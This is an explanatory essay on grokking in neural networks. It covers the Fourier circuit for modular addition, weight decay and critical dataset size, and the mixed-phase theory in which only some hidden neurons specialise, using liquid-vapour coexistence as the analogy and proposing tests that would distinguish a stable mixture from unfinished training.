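# Mixed-phase coexistence and partial neuron specialization during grokking

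## Grokking, modular addition and the claim that two kinds of neuron coexist

Grokking is a delay in how some neural networks learn. The network fits its training data almost perfectly but keeps failing on unseen data, and only after much more training does it start to get the unseen data right as well. There are several competing explanations, and some draw on the physics of phase transitions, which are abrupt changes such as water turning to steam. According to one of these, near the point where a general rule becomes worth learning, some of the network's internal units (the hidden neurons) learn the rule while the others stay as they were, and the network can remain divided like this however long training continues. Whether this happens in real networks is an open question, because partial generalisation could also have more ordinary causes.

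### The training and test curves

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples. Experimenters hold back other examples, the test set, to check whether the network has learned a rule or only memorized its training examples.

Power, Burda and colleagues named the effect in *Grokking* (2022). In their best-known run, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible problems. Its training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the held-back half, it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy came close to 100% only near the millionth. In between, the test loss rose before it fell. They had chosen the settings of this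 run to bring out the delay, and with more training data the training and test accuracy curves nearly coincide.

Grokking, in its strict sense, means a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become near perfect. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a forum dialogue between Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry uses the word for any sudden rise in test performance. He reports that in most of the networks he had studied, the rise came before training accuracy passed 50%. Kaarel keeps to the original sense, in which the delay is part of what needs explaining.

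*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the same delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between examples. Neither method has hidden neurons that could divide into two groups, so evidence for such a division has to come from inside a network, not from the training and test curves alone.

### Modular addition

Much of that evidence comes from modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 6 passes the top of the clock and gives 2. The problems fill a p × p table, with a row for each first number a, a column for each second number b, and the answer c in each cell. The experimenter picks some of the p² cells at random for training and leaves the rest blank as the test set. Power and colleagues compare predicting the blank cells to solving a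 Sudoku.

The training fraction is the share of cells in the training set. At p = 7, a training fraction of 0.3 gives 14 cells to learn from and 35 to fill in. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the same fraction at p = 113, or about 3,830 of 12,769 cells, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They saw test accuracy rise after around 10,000 passes through the training set.

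The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) studied a network with 2p inputs, one for each value of a and one for each value of b. For each problem, two inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. The network has p outputs, one for each possible answer, and the largest output determines its answer.

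Networks take longer to generalise when they are trained on less data. On a different table, built from permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near a training fraction of 25 to 30%, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted 384 configurations on modular arithmetic with a less steep law, in which doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter. Gromov adds that when the fraction is too small, the network does not generalise even after long training.

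### How a sum of cosines gives the answer

Nanda and colleagues took a trained network apart and found that it treats numbers as angles. Put the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, and adding b becomes a rotation. For a chosen frequency k, a whole number, the network in effect gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For prime p, this happens only when c is the right answer.

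Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, where the right answer is 2. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer, c = 2, scores highest, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are close behind. The second frequency goes round the circle twice as fast and reorders the wrong answers, so that 5 and 6 tie for second. Both waves peak only at c = 2, and adding them increases the lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding a third wave, k = 3, would bring the right answer's score to 3 and every wrong answer's to −0.5. No other nonzero frequency gives a new wave at p = 7, because k and p − k give the same cosine.

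The extra frequencies matter more as p grows. At p = 113, a single cosine wave scores the right answer only about 0.0015 higher than the next-best answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its outputs. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

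The cosines have to come from somewhere, and in the simplest networks they come from the hidden neurons. A hidden neuron sits between the inputs and the outputs. It multiplies each input by an incoming weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the value on to each output through an outgoing weight. Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task when the nonlinear function is squaring. Each neuron's incoming weights trace one cosine wave over the values of a and another, of the same frequency, over the values of b. For a given problem the neuron therefore receives

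cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂),

where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ fix where each wave starts. Squaring this sum produces, among other terms, twice the product of the two cosines, and by a school identity that product equals

cos(2πk(a + b)/p + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(2πk(a − b)/p + φ₁ − φ₂).

The first of these contains the sum a + b. If the outgoing weights form a cosine over c with phase φ₁ + φ₂, they turn it into the score above. The unwanted waves, such as the one in a − b, have a different phase in every neuron and largely cancel in the sum over many neurons. Accuracy therefore rises with the number of neurons, and a network in which only some neurons carried waves would have a weaker signal and more residual noise.

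Researchers call these waves Fourier features. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 hidden neurons on the full table for p = 23. Every neuron settled on a single frequency, and together they covered all 11. Pure cosines are something of an idealisation. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, the incoming weights tend towards square waves.

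A network can also fit the training cells one at a time. At p = 7 with 14 training cells, storing 14 answers gives perfect training accuracy, and a random guess on any other cell is right one time in seven. A network that ignores the order of its inputs also gets the mirror images of its stored cells right, because 3 + 6 equals 6 + 3. Each new training cell needs another stored answer, whereas the same few waves fill in the whole table.

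### Weight decay, the critical dataset size and random seeds

Both methods can reach perfect training accuracy, so something else has to favour one of them. In many experiments it is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The quantity that training lowers becomes

loss = training error + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their account of grokking on this. They speak of circuits, meaning the internal mechanisms by which a network computes its answers, and call a circuit efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. In their experiments, networks that could only memorise, because their training labels were random, needed larger weights as the dataset grew. For networks that had generalised, the size of the dataset made no difference.

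Memorising and generalising solutions must therefore be equally favoured at some number of training examples, called the critical dataset size. Above this size, weight decay gradually shifts the network from the memorising circuit, which it learns quickly, to the generalising one, which it learns slowly, and this shift produces grokking. Below it, the memorising solution is favoured. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since Gromov obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that gradient descent itself also favours small weights.

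The critical dataset size may be smaller than the smallest dataset on which anyone has observed grokking. Networks take much longer to grok as data become scarce, so a network trained on slightly more data than the critical size may need more training than anyone gives it. Varma and colleagues put the critical size for modular addition well below the smallest dataset on which others had demonstrated grokking.

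It also varies from run to run. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the network's starting weights and often the choice of training cells. Varma and colleagues found that circuits from different seeds differ considerably in efficiency, which changes the critical size, and they suggest that some sets of frequencies may be more efficient than others. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the training cells fixed while varying the seed, so any differences had to come from the starting weights and the course of training.

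### The coexistence claim and its rivals

The claim that two kinds of neuron coexist comes from Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They consider networks with one hidden layer, trained with random noise until equilibrium, when individual weights still fluctuate but their statistics no longer change. In their approximation, the weights of different hidden neurons are independent samples from the same probability distribution. The claim depends on the shape of that distribution along one direction, which measures how strongly a neuron's incoming weights overlap with a feature of the target. For modular addition, that feature is a Fourier wave.

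With little data or much noise, the distribution of neurons' overlap with the feature has a single peak at zero. With enough data, the peaks lie away from zero and all the neurons have specialised. In between, the theory predicts a range of conditions in which both kinds of peak have substantial probability, so a neuron picked at random may belong to either. Rubin and colleagues call this a mixed phase and liken the specialised neurons to droplets in a vapour. Neurons are drawn towards the feature by the discrepancy, which is the part of the target that the network has not yet fitted. Each neuron that specialises reduces the discrepancy and so weakens the pull on the others, which keeps the mixture stable. If this is right, a network that has only partly generalised may already have finished training.

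Others would say that a half-generalised network is still on its way to generalising fully. Varma and colleagues, who saw a few networks end at middling test accuracy (semi-grokking), guess that many of these would have done so with more time. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* likens memorisation to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass, and later generalisation to the slow settling of that glass. Its experiments on transformers found no entropy barrier (a bottleneck of rare intermediate states) between memorising and generalising.

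Two groups of neurons can also appear for reasons unrelated to equilibrium. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the frequencies within a neuron compete and that the neuron's random starting weights determine which one wins, so neurons need not all be equally far along at a given moment. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla studied the task of determining whether the number of ones among a few chosen bits is odd. During grokking, the weights of a small subset of neurons grew rapidly while those of the others slowly shrank. A snapshot taken halfway would show two kinds of neuron in a network that was still changing.

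Averaging across seeds can suggest a mixture even when no single network is mixed. If five runs out of ten end at 100% test accuracy and five near zero, the average is about 50%, though no run has half-generalised. Varma and colleagues also raise the possibility that a single network trained near the critical dataset size may keep both a memorising and a generalising circuit. That would be a lasting mixture of two ways of computing, but the circuits might share neurons, in which case there would not be two separate populations of neurons.

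These interpretations are compatible, but they are hard to compare because their proponents measure different things. Bi and colleagues complain that the physical explanations of grokking have no common set of tests.

### Target-agnostic does not mean memorising

The theory of Rubin and colleagues divides neurons into two populations. Specialised neurons have incoming weights that have aligned with a feature of the target, while the weights of target-agnostic neurons still fluctuate around zero overlap with it. Nothing in the calculation makes the second group store training examples. It could hardly do so for modular addition, because the calculation uses all p² cells of the addition table, with none held back for testing, and produces the transition by lowering the noise. Rubin and colleagues say that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance, though they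 do see such a gap when they train on finite datasets.

Retellings often change the terms of this result. *Grokking as a Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey on a personal website, presents it as a theorem about a "memorizing phase" at zero overlap and a "generalizing phase" at full overlap. Its later description of the mixed phase is closer to the original, with a majority of neurons unchanged and a minority specialised. The substitution is easy to make because so much other writing on grokking contrasts memorising with generalising. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, a popular explainer by Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), describes whole models switching from one to the other. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), compares two regions of the loss landscape, where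 each point is a setting of all the network's weights, so its contrast also concerns whole networks rather than individual neurons.

Memorising neurons may well exist. The term fits a neuron whose removal lowers accuracy on training examples that no general rule explains, such as examples with wrong labels. A target-agnostic neuron might pass that test, or it might contribute almost nothing to the output. Distinguishing these cases requires removing the neuron and checking which training examples the network then gets wrong, because the neuron's overlap with the target is not enough to tell them apart.

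## How liquid and gas coexist, and what would show the same in a network

Rubin and colleagues took the term "mixed phase" from the physics of fluids. When a sealed vessel of suitable size holds water at a constant 100 °C, part of the water stays liquid and part stays vapour. The reasons this mixture lasts also indicate what a network would need for a lasting mixture of neurons.

### Why a compressed gas separates

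James Clerk Maxwell, in *On the Dynamical Evidence of the Molecular Constitution of Bodies* (1875), attributed a fluid's pressure to the motion of its molecules, which raises it, and the attraction between them, which lowers it. In a thin gas the motion matters most, so compression raises the pressure. At a low enough temperature, further compression brings the molecules so close that the effect of attraction grows faster than the effect of motion, and the pressure falls. When the molecules are closer still, they repel one another, and the pressure rises steeply.

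Van der Waals's equation reproduces this rise, fall and second rise. *Thermodynamics of Phase Transitions II*, a set of university lecture notes, gives it in the form

(P + 3/V²)(3V − 1) = 8T.

Here P, V and T are the pressure, volume and absolute temperature, each as a multiple of its value at the fluid's critical point. Above the critical temperature (T = 1), no amount of compression makes the gas separate. At T = 0.9, the equation gives these pressures for a fluid of uniform density, with compression running from left to right:

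| Volume V | 3.00 | 2.35 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.603 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure P | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.16 |

Between V = 1.53 and V = 0.72, the pressure falls as the volume shrinks, so a uniform fluid is unstable. If one region becomes slightly denser by chance, its pressure drops, and the surrounding fluid squeezes it until it is denser still. The experimenter can't prevent this because, as Maxwell pointed out, the vessel fixes only the total volume, and the density can vary from one part of the fluid to another.

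Every pressure between 0.42 and 0.72 occurs at three different volumes, so the curve alone does not determine the pressure at which liquid and vapour coexist. Maxwell found this pressure by imagining a round trip. The fluid goes from vapour to liquid along the curve, staying uniform throughout, and returns as a mixture along a horizontal line of constant pressure. Since the temperature never changes, the trip cannot turn any heat into work. Work is the area under a pressure curve, so the horizontal line must cut off equal areas above and below it. At T = 0.9 this rule, called the Maxwell construction, puts the line at P = 0.647, where the liquid has a volume of 0.603 and the vapour 2.35. The area under the curve between those two volumes is 1.129, the same as the area of the rectangle under the line.

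The free energy leads to the same result. It is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy, and a system at constant temperature and volume settles where it is lowest. If the pressure is held constant instead of the volume, the system minimises the free energy plus pressure times volume. For a uniform fluid at T = 0.9 and P = 0.647, a plot of this sum against volume has two minima of equal height, one for the liquid and one for the vapour, with a maximum between them at V = 1.09. At a higher pressure the liquid's minimum is the lower of the two, and at a lower pressure the vapour's is. The minima are level exactly when Maxwell's areas are equal.

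### The lever rule

Once both phases are present, further compression turns vapour into liquid while the pressure stays the same. Each phase also keeps its own density, and only the amounts change. If one gram of the substance fills a volume v, and a gram of pure liquid or pure vapour would fill v_L or v_V, then

vapour's share of the mass = (v − v_L) / (v_V − v_L).

This is the lever rule. For water at 100 °C, Harvey (1998), in *Thermodynamic Properties of Water*, lists 1.043 cm³ per gram for the liquid and 1,671.8 cm³ per gram for the vapour. One gram in a vessel of 418.7 cm³ is therefore

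(418.7 − 1.0) / (1,671.8 − 1.0) = 0.25,

or one quarter vapour. In a vessel twice as large, about half of the gram is vapour. The average density has halved, but the liquid is as dense as before and so is the vapour, and the pressure is still 0.101 MPa, about one atmosphere.

The liquid's share also depends on whether it is measured by mass or by volume. In the smaller vessel, the liquid makes up three quarters of the mass but less than 0.2% of the volume. Similarly, a small minority of a network's neurons could produce most of its output, so the share of specialised neurons need not match the test accuracy.

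### What holds the minima level

This depends on the sealed vessel's fixed volume. If a piston under a constant load replaced the lid, the pressure would be fixed and the volume could change. The Cambridge course notes *Phase transitions* explain that at any pressure other than the coexistence pressure, the free energy is lowest when the fluid is all gas or all liquid. At exactly the coexistence pressure, every proportion of liquid to gas has the same free energy, so nothing restores a particular proportion after a disturbance. In the sealed vessel, if too much vapour condenses, the pressure drops and some of the liquid evaporates again.

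In a first-order transition, two distinct states exchange stability, so a measured quantity such as density jumps. The transition alone leaves the system in one phase or the other. A stable mixture also needs a constraint or feedback that keeps the free-energy minima of the two states equally deep.

In a network this requirement is strict. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, the probability that a neuron has overlap Φ with the target's feature is proportional to

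e^(−d·S(Φ)),

where S has minima like those of the free energy and d, in their first model, is the number of inputs. The exponent without its minus sign, d·S(Φ), is called the action: the negative logarithm of the probability, up to a constant. Suppose that one minimum of S is higher than the other by only 0.01. With 150 inputs, neurons near the higher minimum are about 4.5 times rarer, if the two minima are equally wide. With 15,000 inputs they are rarer by a factor of about 10⁶⁵, which means that no network would ever contain one. Both kinds of neuron can be common only if the minima are level to within roughly 1/d, and it would take very fine tuning to achieve that by choosing the amount of data. In this theory the discrepancy does the levelling, because it shrinks as neurons specialise.

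### Metastability, nucleation and hysteresis

A fluid can stay uniform even after separation becomes favourable. At T = 0.9, condensation becomes favourable once vapour is compressed to V = 2.35, but the uniform vapour only becomes unstable at V = 1.53. Between these volumes the uniform vapour is metastable, which means it persists because a barrier separates it from a more favoured state.

The barrier comes from the surface of the droplets. A small droplet has a lot of surface for its volume, and creating surface requires free energy. *Thermodynamics of Phase Transitions II* derives a threshold radius, below which droplets shrink and above which they grow. The threshold is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the vapour's pressure and the coexistence pressure, so raising that ratio from 1.10 to 1.21 halves the threshold. Random motion forms droplets of all sizes,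 but large ones are rare, so nucleation, the appearance of a droplet large enough to grow, may take a very long time in vapour just past the coexistence point.

Metastability makes the outcome depend on history, an effect called hysteresis. At T = 0.9, vapour can survive up to P = 0.72 as the pressure slowly rises, and liquid can survive down to P = 0.42 as the pressure slowly falls. Between these two pressures, the vessel may contain either phase, depending on the direction of approach. Continuous transitions have no metastable phases, as the Oxford slides *Thermodynamics lecture 12. Phase change* note, so hysteresis at equilibrium points to a first-order transition. But a system that relaxes slowly can also depend on its history for a while, even without a barrier.

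### Why a network has no droplets in space

Liquid can gather in one corner of a vessel because molecules attract only their near neighbours. Neurons in a hidden layer have no neighbours, and each affects the others through the output they all contribute to. This is similar to a mean-field model in physics, where every unit interacts equally with every other.

Splitting such a system into two phases can greatly raise its energy. Suppose 100 small magnets all interact with one another, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and their energy is −M²/200, where M is the sum of all 100 values. If all the magnets point up, the energy is −50. If half point up and half down, M is zero and so is the energy. The two halves would have an energy of −12.5 each on their own, so the interaction between them adds 25. This added energy grows in proportion to the number of magnets, whereas in a large fluid the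 energy of the surface between liquid and vapour is negligible next to the total. *Ensemble Inequivalence in Mean-field Models of Magnetism* uses an all-to-all magnet to show why separation need not be favourable.

The Maxwell construction therefore doesn't carry over automatically to a network. According to *Phase transitions in systems with non-additive long-range interactions* (2013), mean-field theory with that construction becomes exact when the interaction range is long but still much shorter than the system. Neurons that all feed the same output have no such separation between interaction range and system size.

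A network could still be mixed for a different reason. In the magnet, each unit that flips up strengthens the pull on the others to do the same, which drives the whole system to one side. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, each neuron that specialises weakens the pull on the others to specialise. They state that the spatial meaning of "droplets" does not apply to neurons. There is no surface or threshold radius. Each neuron has to cross its own barrier, and the two states are distinct because the number of inputs is large, whereas in a fluid it would be the number of molecules.

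### Three meanings of coexistence

Writers on grokking could use the word "coexistence" for any of the following:

- One trained network contains two populations of neurons, some specialised and some target-agnostic. This is the mixed-phase claim.
- Training from different random seeds produces two kinds of network, though each network may be uniform inside.
- The network as a whole has two locally stable states for the same training data, and it stays in whichever one it has reached, at least for a long time.

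Pooling neurons from many networks can make a mixture of networks look like a mixture within each network. Suppose ten networks have 100 neurons each. If 30 neurons have specialised in every network, a histogram of all 1,000 neurons has 300 in one peak and 700 in the other. The histogram looks the same if all the neurons have specialised in three networks and none in the other seven. In their test of the cubic-function model, Rubin and colleagues pooled neurons in this way from 200 networks with different starting weights and training examples, so their histogram alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

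Counting the specialised neurons in each network would show whether neurons specialise independently or each network specialises completely or not at all. If each neuron specialises independently with a probability of 30%, the share of specialised neurons in networks of 100 neurons has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If instead 30% of the networks specialise completely and the rest do not specialise, the standard deviation is about 46 points.

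Bi and colleagues summarise each network in a single number, and the distribution of that number across seeds has one peak even near the transition. This is evidence against the networks falling into two distinct kinds, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of neurons within each network, because a set of equally mixed networks would also give one peak.

When the whole network has two stable states, different seeds often end in different ones. But every seed might reach the same state, and then only a run that starts in the other state would reveal that it is stable too. Conversely, seeds can end differently even when there is only one stable state, because some need more time to reach it.

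These meanings can differ greatly in simulated fluids. *The droplet evaporation/condensation transition in a finite volume* reports two peaks in the distribution of cluster sizes near the point where a large droplet first forms. One peak comes from configurations with a single large droplet, and the other from vapour with only small clusters. Each peak corresponds to a state of the whole box, and the state with the large droplet is itself a mixture of liquid and vapour.

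### Tests for a stable mixture

Five kinds of measurement can help to distinguish a stable mixture of neurons from a network that needs more training.

| What the experimenter examines or changes | Stable mixture | Unfinished training |
|---|---|---|
| The overlaps of the neurons within one network | Two separate groups, one around zero and one away from it | Many intermediate values, or two groups if each neuron specialises quickly but at a different time |
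| The amount of training data | More data raises the specialised share, while the typical overlap in each group stays nearly the same | More data also raises the share reached after a fixed number of steps, and the overlaps may shift |
| The length of training | The share settles and then fluctuates around a constant value | The share keeps changing |
| The starting weights | Every start leads to the same share | Different starts give different shares, which move closer together with time |
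| The size of the system | The groups become more distinct, and the mixture survives over a range of dataset sizes that does not shrink to nothing | The range with partial results depends on how long training lasts, and longer training shrinks or moves it |

The most direct sign of two populations within one network is two peaks in the distribution of neuron overlaps, one near zero for unspecialised neurons and one away from zero for specialised neurons. In the cubic-function model, however, specialised neurons can have an overlap near +1 or −1, so a fully specialised network also has two peaks, and a mixed one has a third at zero. Some neurons may stay near zero for an unrelated reason, for instance because they output zero for every input and no longer receive any training signal. A single peak doesn't rule out two populations, since in a small system the two groups can be broad enough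 to merge.

The share of specialised neurons rises with the amount of data whether the two groups coexist stably or training is unfinished, because networks with more data also learn faster. Under the lever rule, the groups should also keep their properties while their sizes change. But if neurons specialise abruptly, one at a time, an unfinished network would also contain two groups with fixed overlaps, and only longer training would show that one was still growing at the expense of the other.

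A plateau in training is weak evidence of equilibrium, since grokking itself follows a long plateau in test accuracy, and a metastable state can last even longer. If the share of specialized neurons rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in training, it looks almost flat on a linear time axis. Reducing the learning rate to zero also stops any network from changing, whether or not it has reached equilibrium.

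A more reliable test trains two networks on the same smaller dataset, one starting from random weights and the other from weights that already generalise. If the share of specialised neurons rises in the first and falls in the second until they meet, neither network is simply on its way to full generalisation. The comparison has to include the neurons as well as test accuracy, because different sets of neurons can produce the same accuracy. If the shares don't meet, there may be a barrier, or training may just be slow, and telling which requires measuring escape times. A stable mixture is still possible in that case, since one of the two networks may be stuck in a metastable state.

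The remaining check is to vary the size of the system, because a result at one size can mislead. For example, a simulated fluid in a small box has a loop in its pressure curve much like the one in van der Waals's equation. *Shapes of a liquid droplet in a periodic box* (2015) warns against reading this loop as a sign of metastable vapour. *On thermodynamic stability and ensemble equivalence at coexistence* (2021) notes that such loops are usually attributed to the interface between the two phases, and that simulations clearly show them shrinking as the system grows.

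In a network, a better test for coexistence is how the range of data over which both kinds of neuron appear changes with system size. Without feedback, that range should shrink roughly as 1/d, but Rubin and colleagues predict that feedback keeps it at a finite width however large the system becomes. A transition that sharpens with size is not enough to show coexistence, because continuous transitions sharpen too.

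Adding hidden neurons alone gives a more precise estimate of the share in each network, but it does not make the peaks more distinct, because in this theory their distinctness depends on the number of inputs. Rubin and colleagues therefore increase the width, the number of inputs and the amount of data together, and adjust the noise and weight decay to match. Bi and colleagues increase p, the size of the addition table, but keep the transformer the same, so sharpening in their experiments does not directly test the same limit.

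## A network learning a cubic function: the first calculation of a mixed phase

Rubin and colleagues first calculated their mixed phase for a network that learns a cubic function of its inputs. The target's feature is a single direction, so one number per neuron is enough to describe the hidden layer. Readers can therefore follow the calculation from the training rule to the mixture and see where it relies on approximation.

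### The network, the target and the noise

Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A hidden neuron with incoming weights w outputs erf(w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of the numbers in x and erf is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The network multiplies the output of each of its N hidden neurons by an outgoing weight and adds up the results.

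The target depends on x only through one direction, a vector w* of length 1. With z standing for w*·x, it is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z).

The expression in brackets is uncorrelated with z, so a network can learn the linear part without learning any of the cubic part. In the main experiments ε is −0.3, so the cubic part accounts for about 35% of the target's variance. A neuron's overlap with the target's direction is Φ = w·w*. With 150 inputs and no data, weight decay and noise would produce overlaps of about ±0.06, while a specialised neuron has an overlap close to ±1.

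Rubin and colleagues train the network by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and a small random kick at every step. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, a review of this line of work, give the equilibrium distribution of the weights as e^(−L/T), up to a constant factor, where L is the loss including weight decay and T is the strength of the kicks. For squared error, it has the form

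exp(−(sum of squared errors)/2σ²) × exp(−weight penalty).

This is Bayes's rule. The first factor is the likelihood of the training labels if they contained random noise of variance σ², and the second is the prior, the distribution the weights would have without any data. A fully equilibrated network is therefore a random sample from a Bayesian posterior, and the experimenter controls σ² by setting the strength of the kicks. A lower σ² penalizes every error more heavily.

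Real training may not reach equilibrium. Ringel and colleagues point to slow drift among weight settings that fit the data equally well, and to possible entropy barriers. But they find good support for equilibrium in quantities such as the network's outputs.

### From one posterior to one action per neuron

The posterior covers the weights of all the neurons together, and the neurons interact because the error depends on their combined output. To separate them, Rubin and colleagues begin by averaging over the outgoing weights, whose prior is normal with variance σ_a²/N. For fixed incoming weights, the outputs at two inputs x and x′ then have the covariance

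K(x, x′) = (σ_a²/N) × Σ erf(w·x) erf(w·x′),

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons. This function is the kernel, and it measures how similarly the hidden layer responds to the two inputs. From here on, the training data can influence the incoming weights only through K.

Since K is a sum over many neurons, it should vary little around its average. Rubin and colleagues therefore keep only the terms that are linear in its fluctuations. A linear term in a sum over neurons is itself a sum with one term per neuron, so the posterior splits into identical separate distributions. The action of a single neuron becomes

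(d/2σ_w²)|w|² − (σ_a²/2N) × [Σ t(x) erf(w·x)]²,

where σ_w²/d is the prior variance of each incoming weight and the sum now runs over the training examples. The quantity t(x) is the discrepancy at x divided by σ². The first term comes from weight decay. The second lowers the action of any neuron whose response correlates with what the network still gets wrong. It contains a square because the outgoing weight can have either sign, so a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one.

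Each neuron's action contains no other neuron's weights, so the neurons affect one another only through the average kernel and the discrepancy, which they share. This approximation requires the network's output to fluctuate little. Rubin and colleagues keep the fluctuations small by dividing both the variance of the outgoing weights and the noise by a large factor χ, which is called mean-field scaling. Ringel and colleagues give the remaining error as order 1/χ.

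Two further simplifications reduce the action to a function of the overlap. With many training examples, the sum over examples becomes n times an average over all possible inputs, and the discrepancy takes the form bz + c(z³ − 3z). Before any learning, b is 1 and c is ε. Both approach zero as the network fits the target. With many inputs, the part of w perpendicular to w* has a nearly constant length and drops out. The action is then d·S(Φ), with

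S(Φ) = Φ²/(2σ_w²) − A × (Φ²/D) × (b − 2cΦ²/D)²,

where D = 1 + 2(σ_w² + Φ²) and A = 2n²σ_a²/(πσ⁴dN).

A barrier can form because of the last bracket. When the overlap is small, the cubic term is negligible, so only the unlearned linear part pulls on the neuron, and weight decay can hold it at zero. When the overlap is large, the cubic term adds to the pull because c is negative, and S can fall again. S then has a minimum at zero and one on each side, with barriers between them. If ε were positive, the linear and cubic terms in the bracket would oppose each other. Rubin and colleagues used a negative ε in both sets of experiments.

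The values of b and c still have to be found. In the simplest case, a network fits the fraction

λ / (λ + σ²/n)

of a component of the target, where λ is the kernel's strength along that component. The overlaps of the neurons determine the kernel, the kernel determines b and c, and b and c determine the distribution of overlaps. Rubin and colleagues solve these equations numerically for values that agree with one another.

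### Why specialisation stops

A specialised neuron responds strongly along the target's direction, which raises λ and so lowers the discrepancy.

This feedback is strong in the main experiments, which use N = 700, n = 3,000, d = 150, σ_w² = 0.5 and σ_a² = 8/700. At σ² = 0.18, A is about 19.2. Suppose the network has learned none of the cubic part (c = −0.3) and is missing 30% of the linear part (b = 0.30). Under the formula, an overlap of 0.7 is then about seven times as probable as an overlap of zero. If b falls by only 0.02, to 0.28, an overlap of 0.7 becomes about 230 times less probable than an overlap of zero.

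The share of specialised neurons therefore corrects itself, much as the pressure in a sealed vessel restores the right amounts of liquid and vapour. As d grows, a smaller change in discrepancy is enough to shift the balance between specialised and unspecialised neurons.

A few specialised neurons can change the discrepancy. If all 700 neurons had an overlap of 0.7, λ for the linear part would be about 0.0024. The noise term σ²/n is 0.00006, so 2.5% of the neurons, or about 18, would contribute as much as the noise term. The vast majority of neurons in a mixed network of this kind may therefore be target-agnostic.

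### Three phases

When the pull is weak, the distribution of overlaps has one peak, at zero. Rubin and colleagues call this phase Gaussian feature learning. The linear discrepancy makes the distribution wider along w* than in other directions, which helps the network fit the linear part, but the network does not learn the cubic part.

As the pull grows, the outer minima fall to the level of the one at zero. The mixed phase then begins, and the overlaps follow a mixture of three normal distributions. Rubin and colleagues place the outer peaks at roughly 1 and −1, but with the settings above, the formula gives values nearer 0.7 and −0.7. Only neurons in the outer peaks carry much of the cubic part, so the network's fit to it starts to improve in this phase.

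When the pull is stronger still, the outer minima are clearly lower than the one at zero, and almost every neuron is specialised. The published experiments on the cubic target cover the first two phases, and the same authors' calculation for modular addition covers all three.

Rubin and colleagues argue that their action becomes exact in the limit of large networks, up to and including the transition to the mixed phase. Slightly beyond the transition, they use it heuristically, arguing that the resulting corrections to the discrepancy are small. The account of the mixed phase itself therefore relies more on the simulations.

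### The trained networks

Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks, with at least four on each of 50 random training sets, for 360,000 passes through the data. They repeated this at several sizes, from about 88 hidden neurons, 53 inputs and 375 training examples up to 1,400 neurons, 212 inputs and 6,000 examples. This scaling leaves S(Φ) unchanged, so larger networks should differ only in having sharper peaks.

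As network size increased, a sharp change developed near σ² = 0.18. The networks had learned almost none of the cubic part above this noise level, but their fit to it began to improve at lower noise. The only noise levels listed for these runs are 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, so the training results alone narrow the transition to somewhere between 0.15 and 0.2.

The distribution of overlaps on either side of the transition is more direct evidence. At the higher noise level, it has a single peak at zero, while at the lower level neurons also cluster near the predicted outer minima. Before the transition, the measured distributions approach the theoretical one as the networks get larger, even for rare overlaps. The match is worse close to the transition, which Rubin and colleagues attribute to the networks' finite size.

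Specialisation also allowed these networks to learn from much less data. In the limit of infinite width, the network becomes a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel that treats all cubic functions of the inputs alike. With 150 inputs, it would need about half a million examples to find the right function, whereas the trained networks had 3,000. This was enough because the linear part of the target, which is easy to learn, points the neurons towards w*, and the cubic part depends on the same direction.

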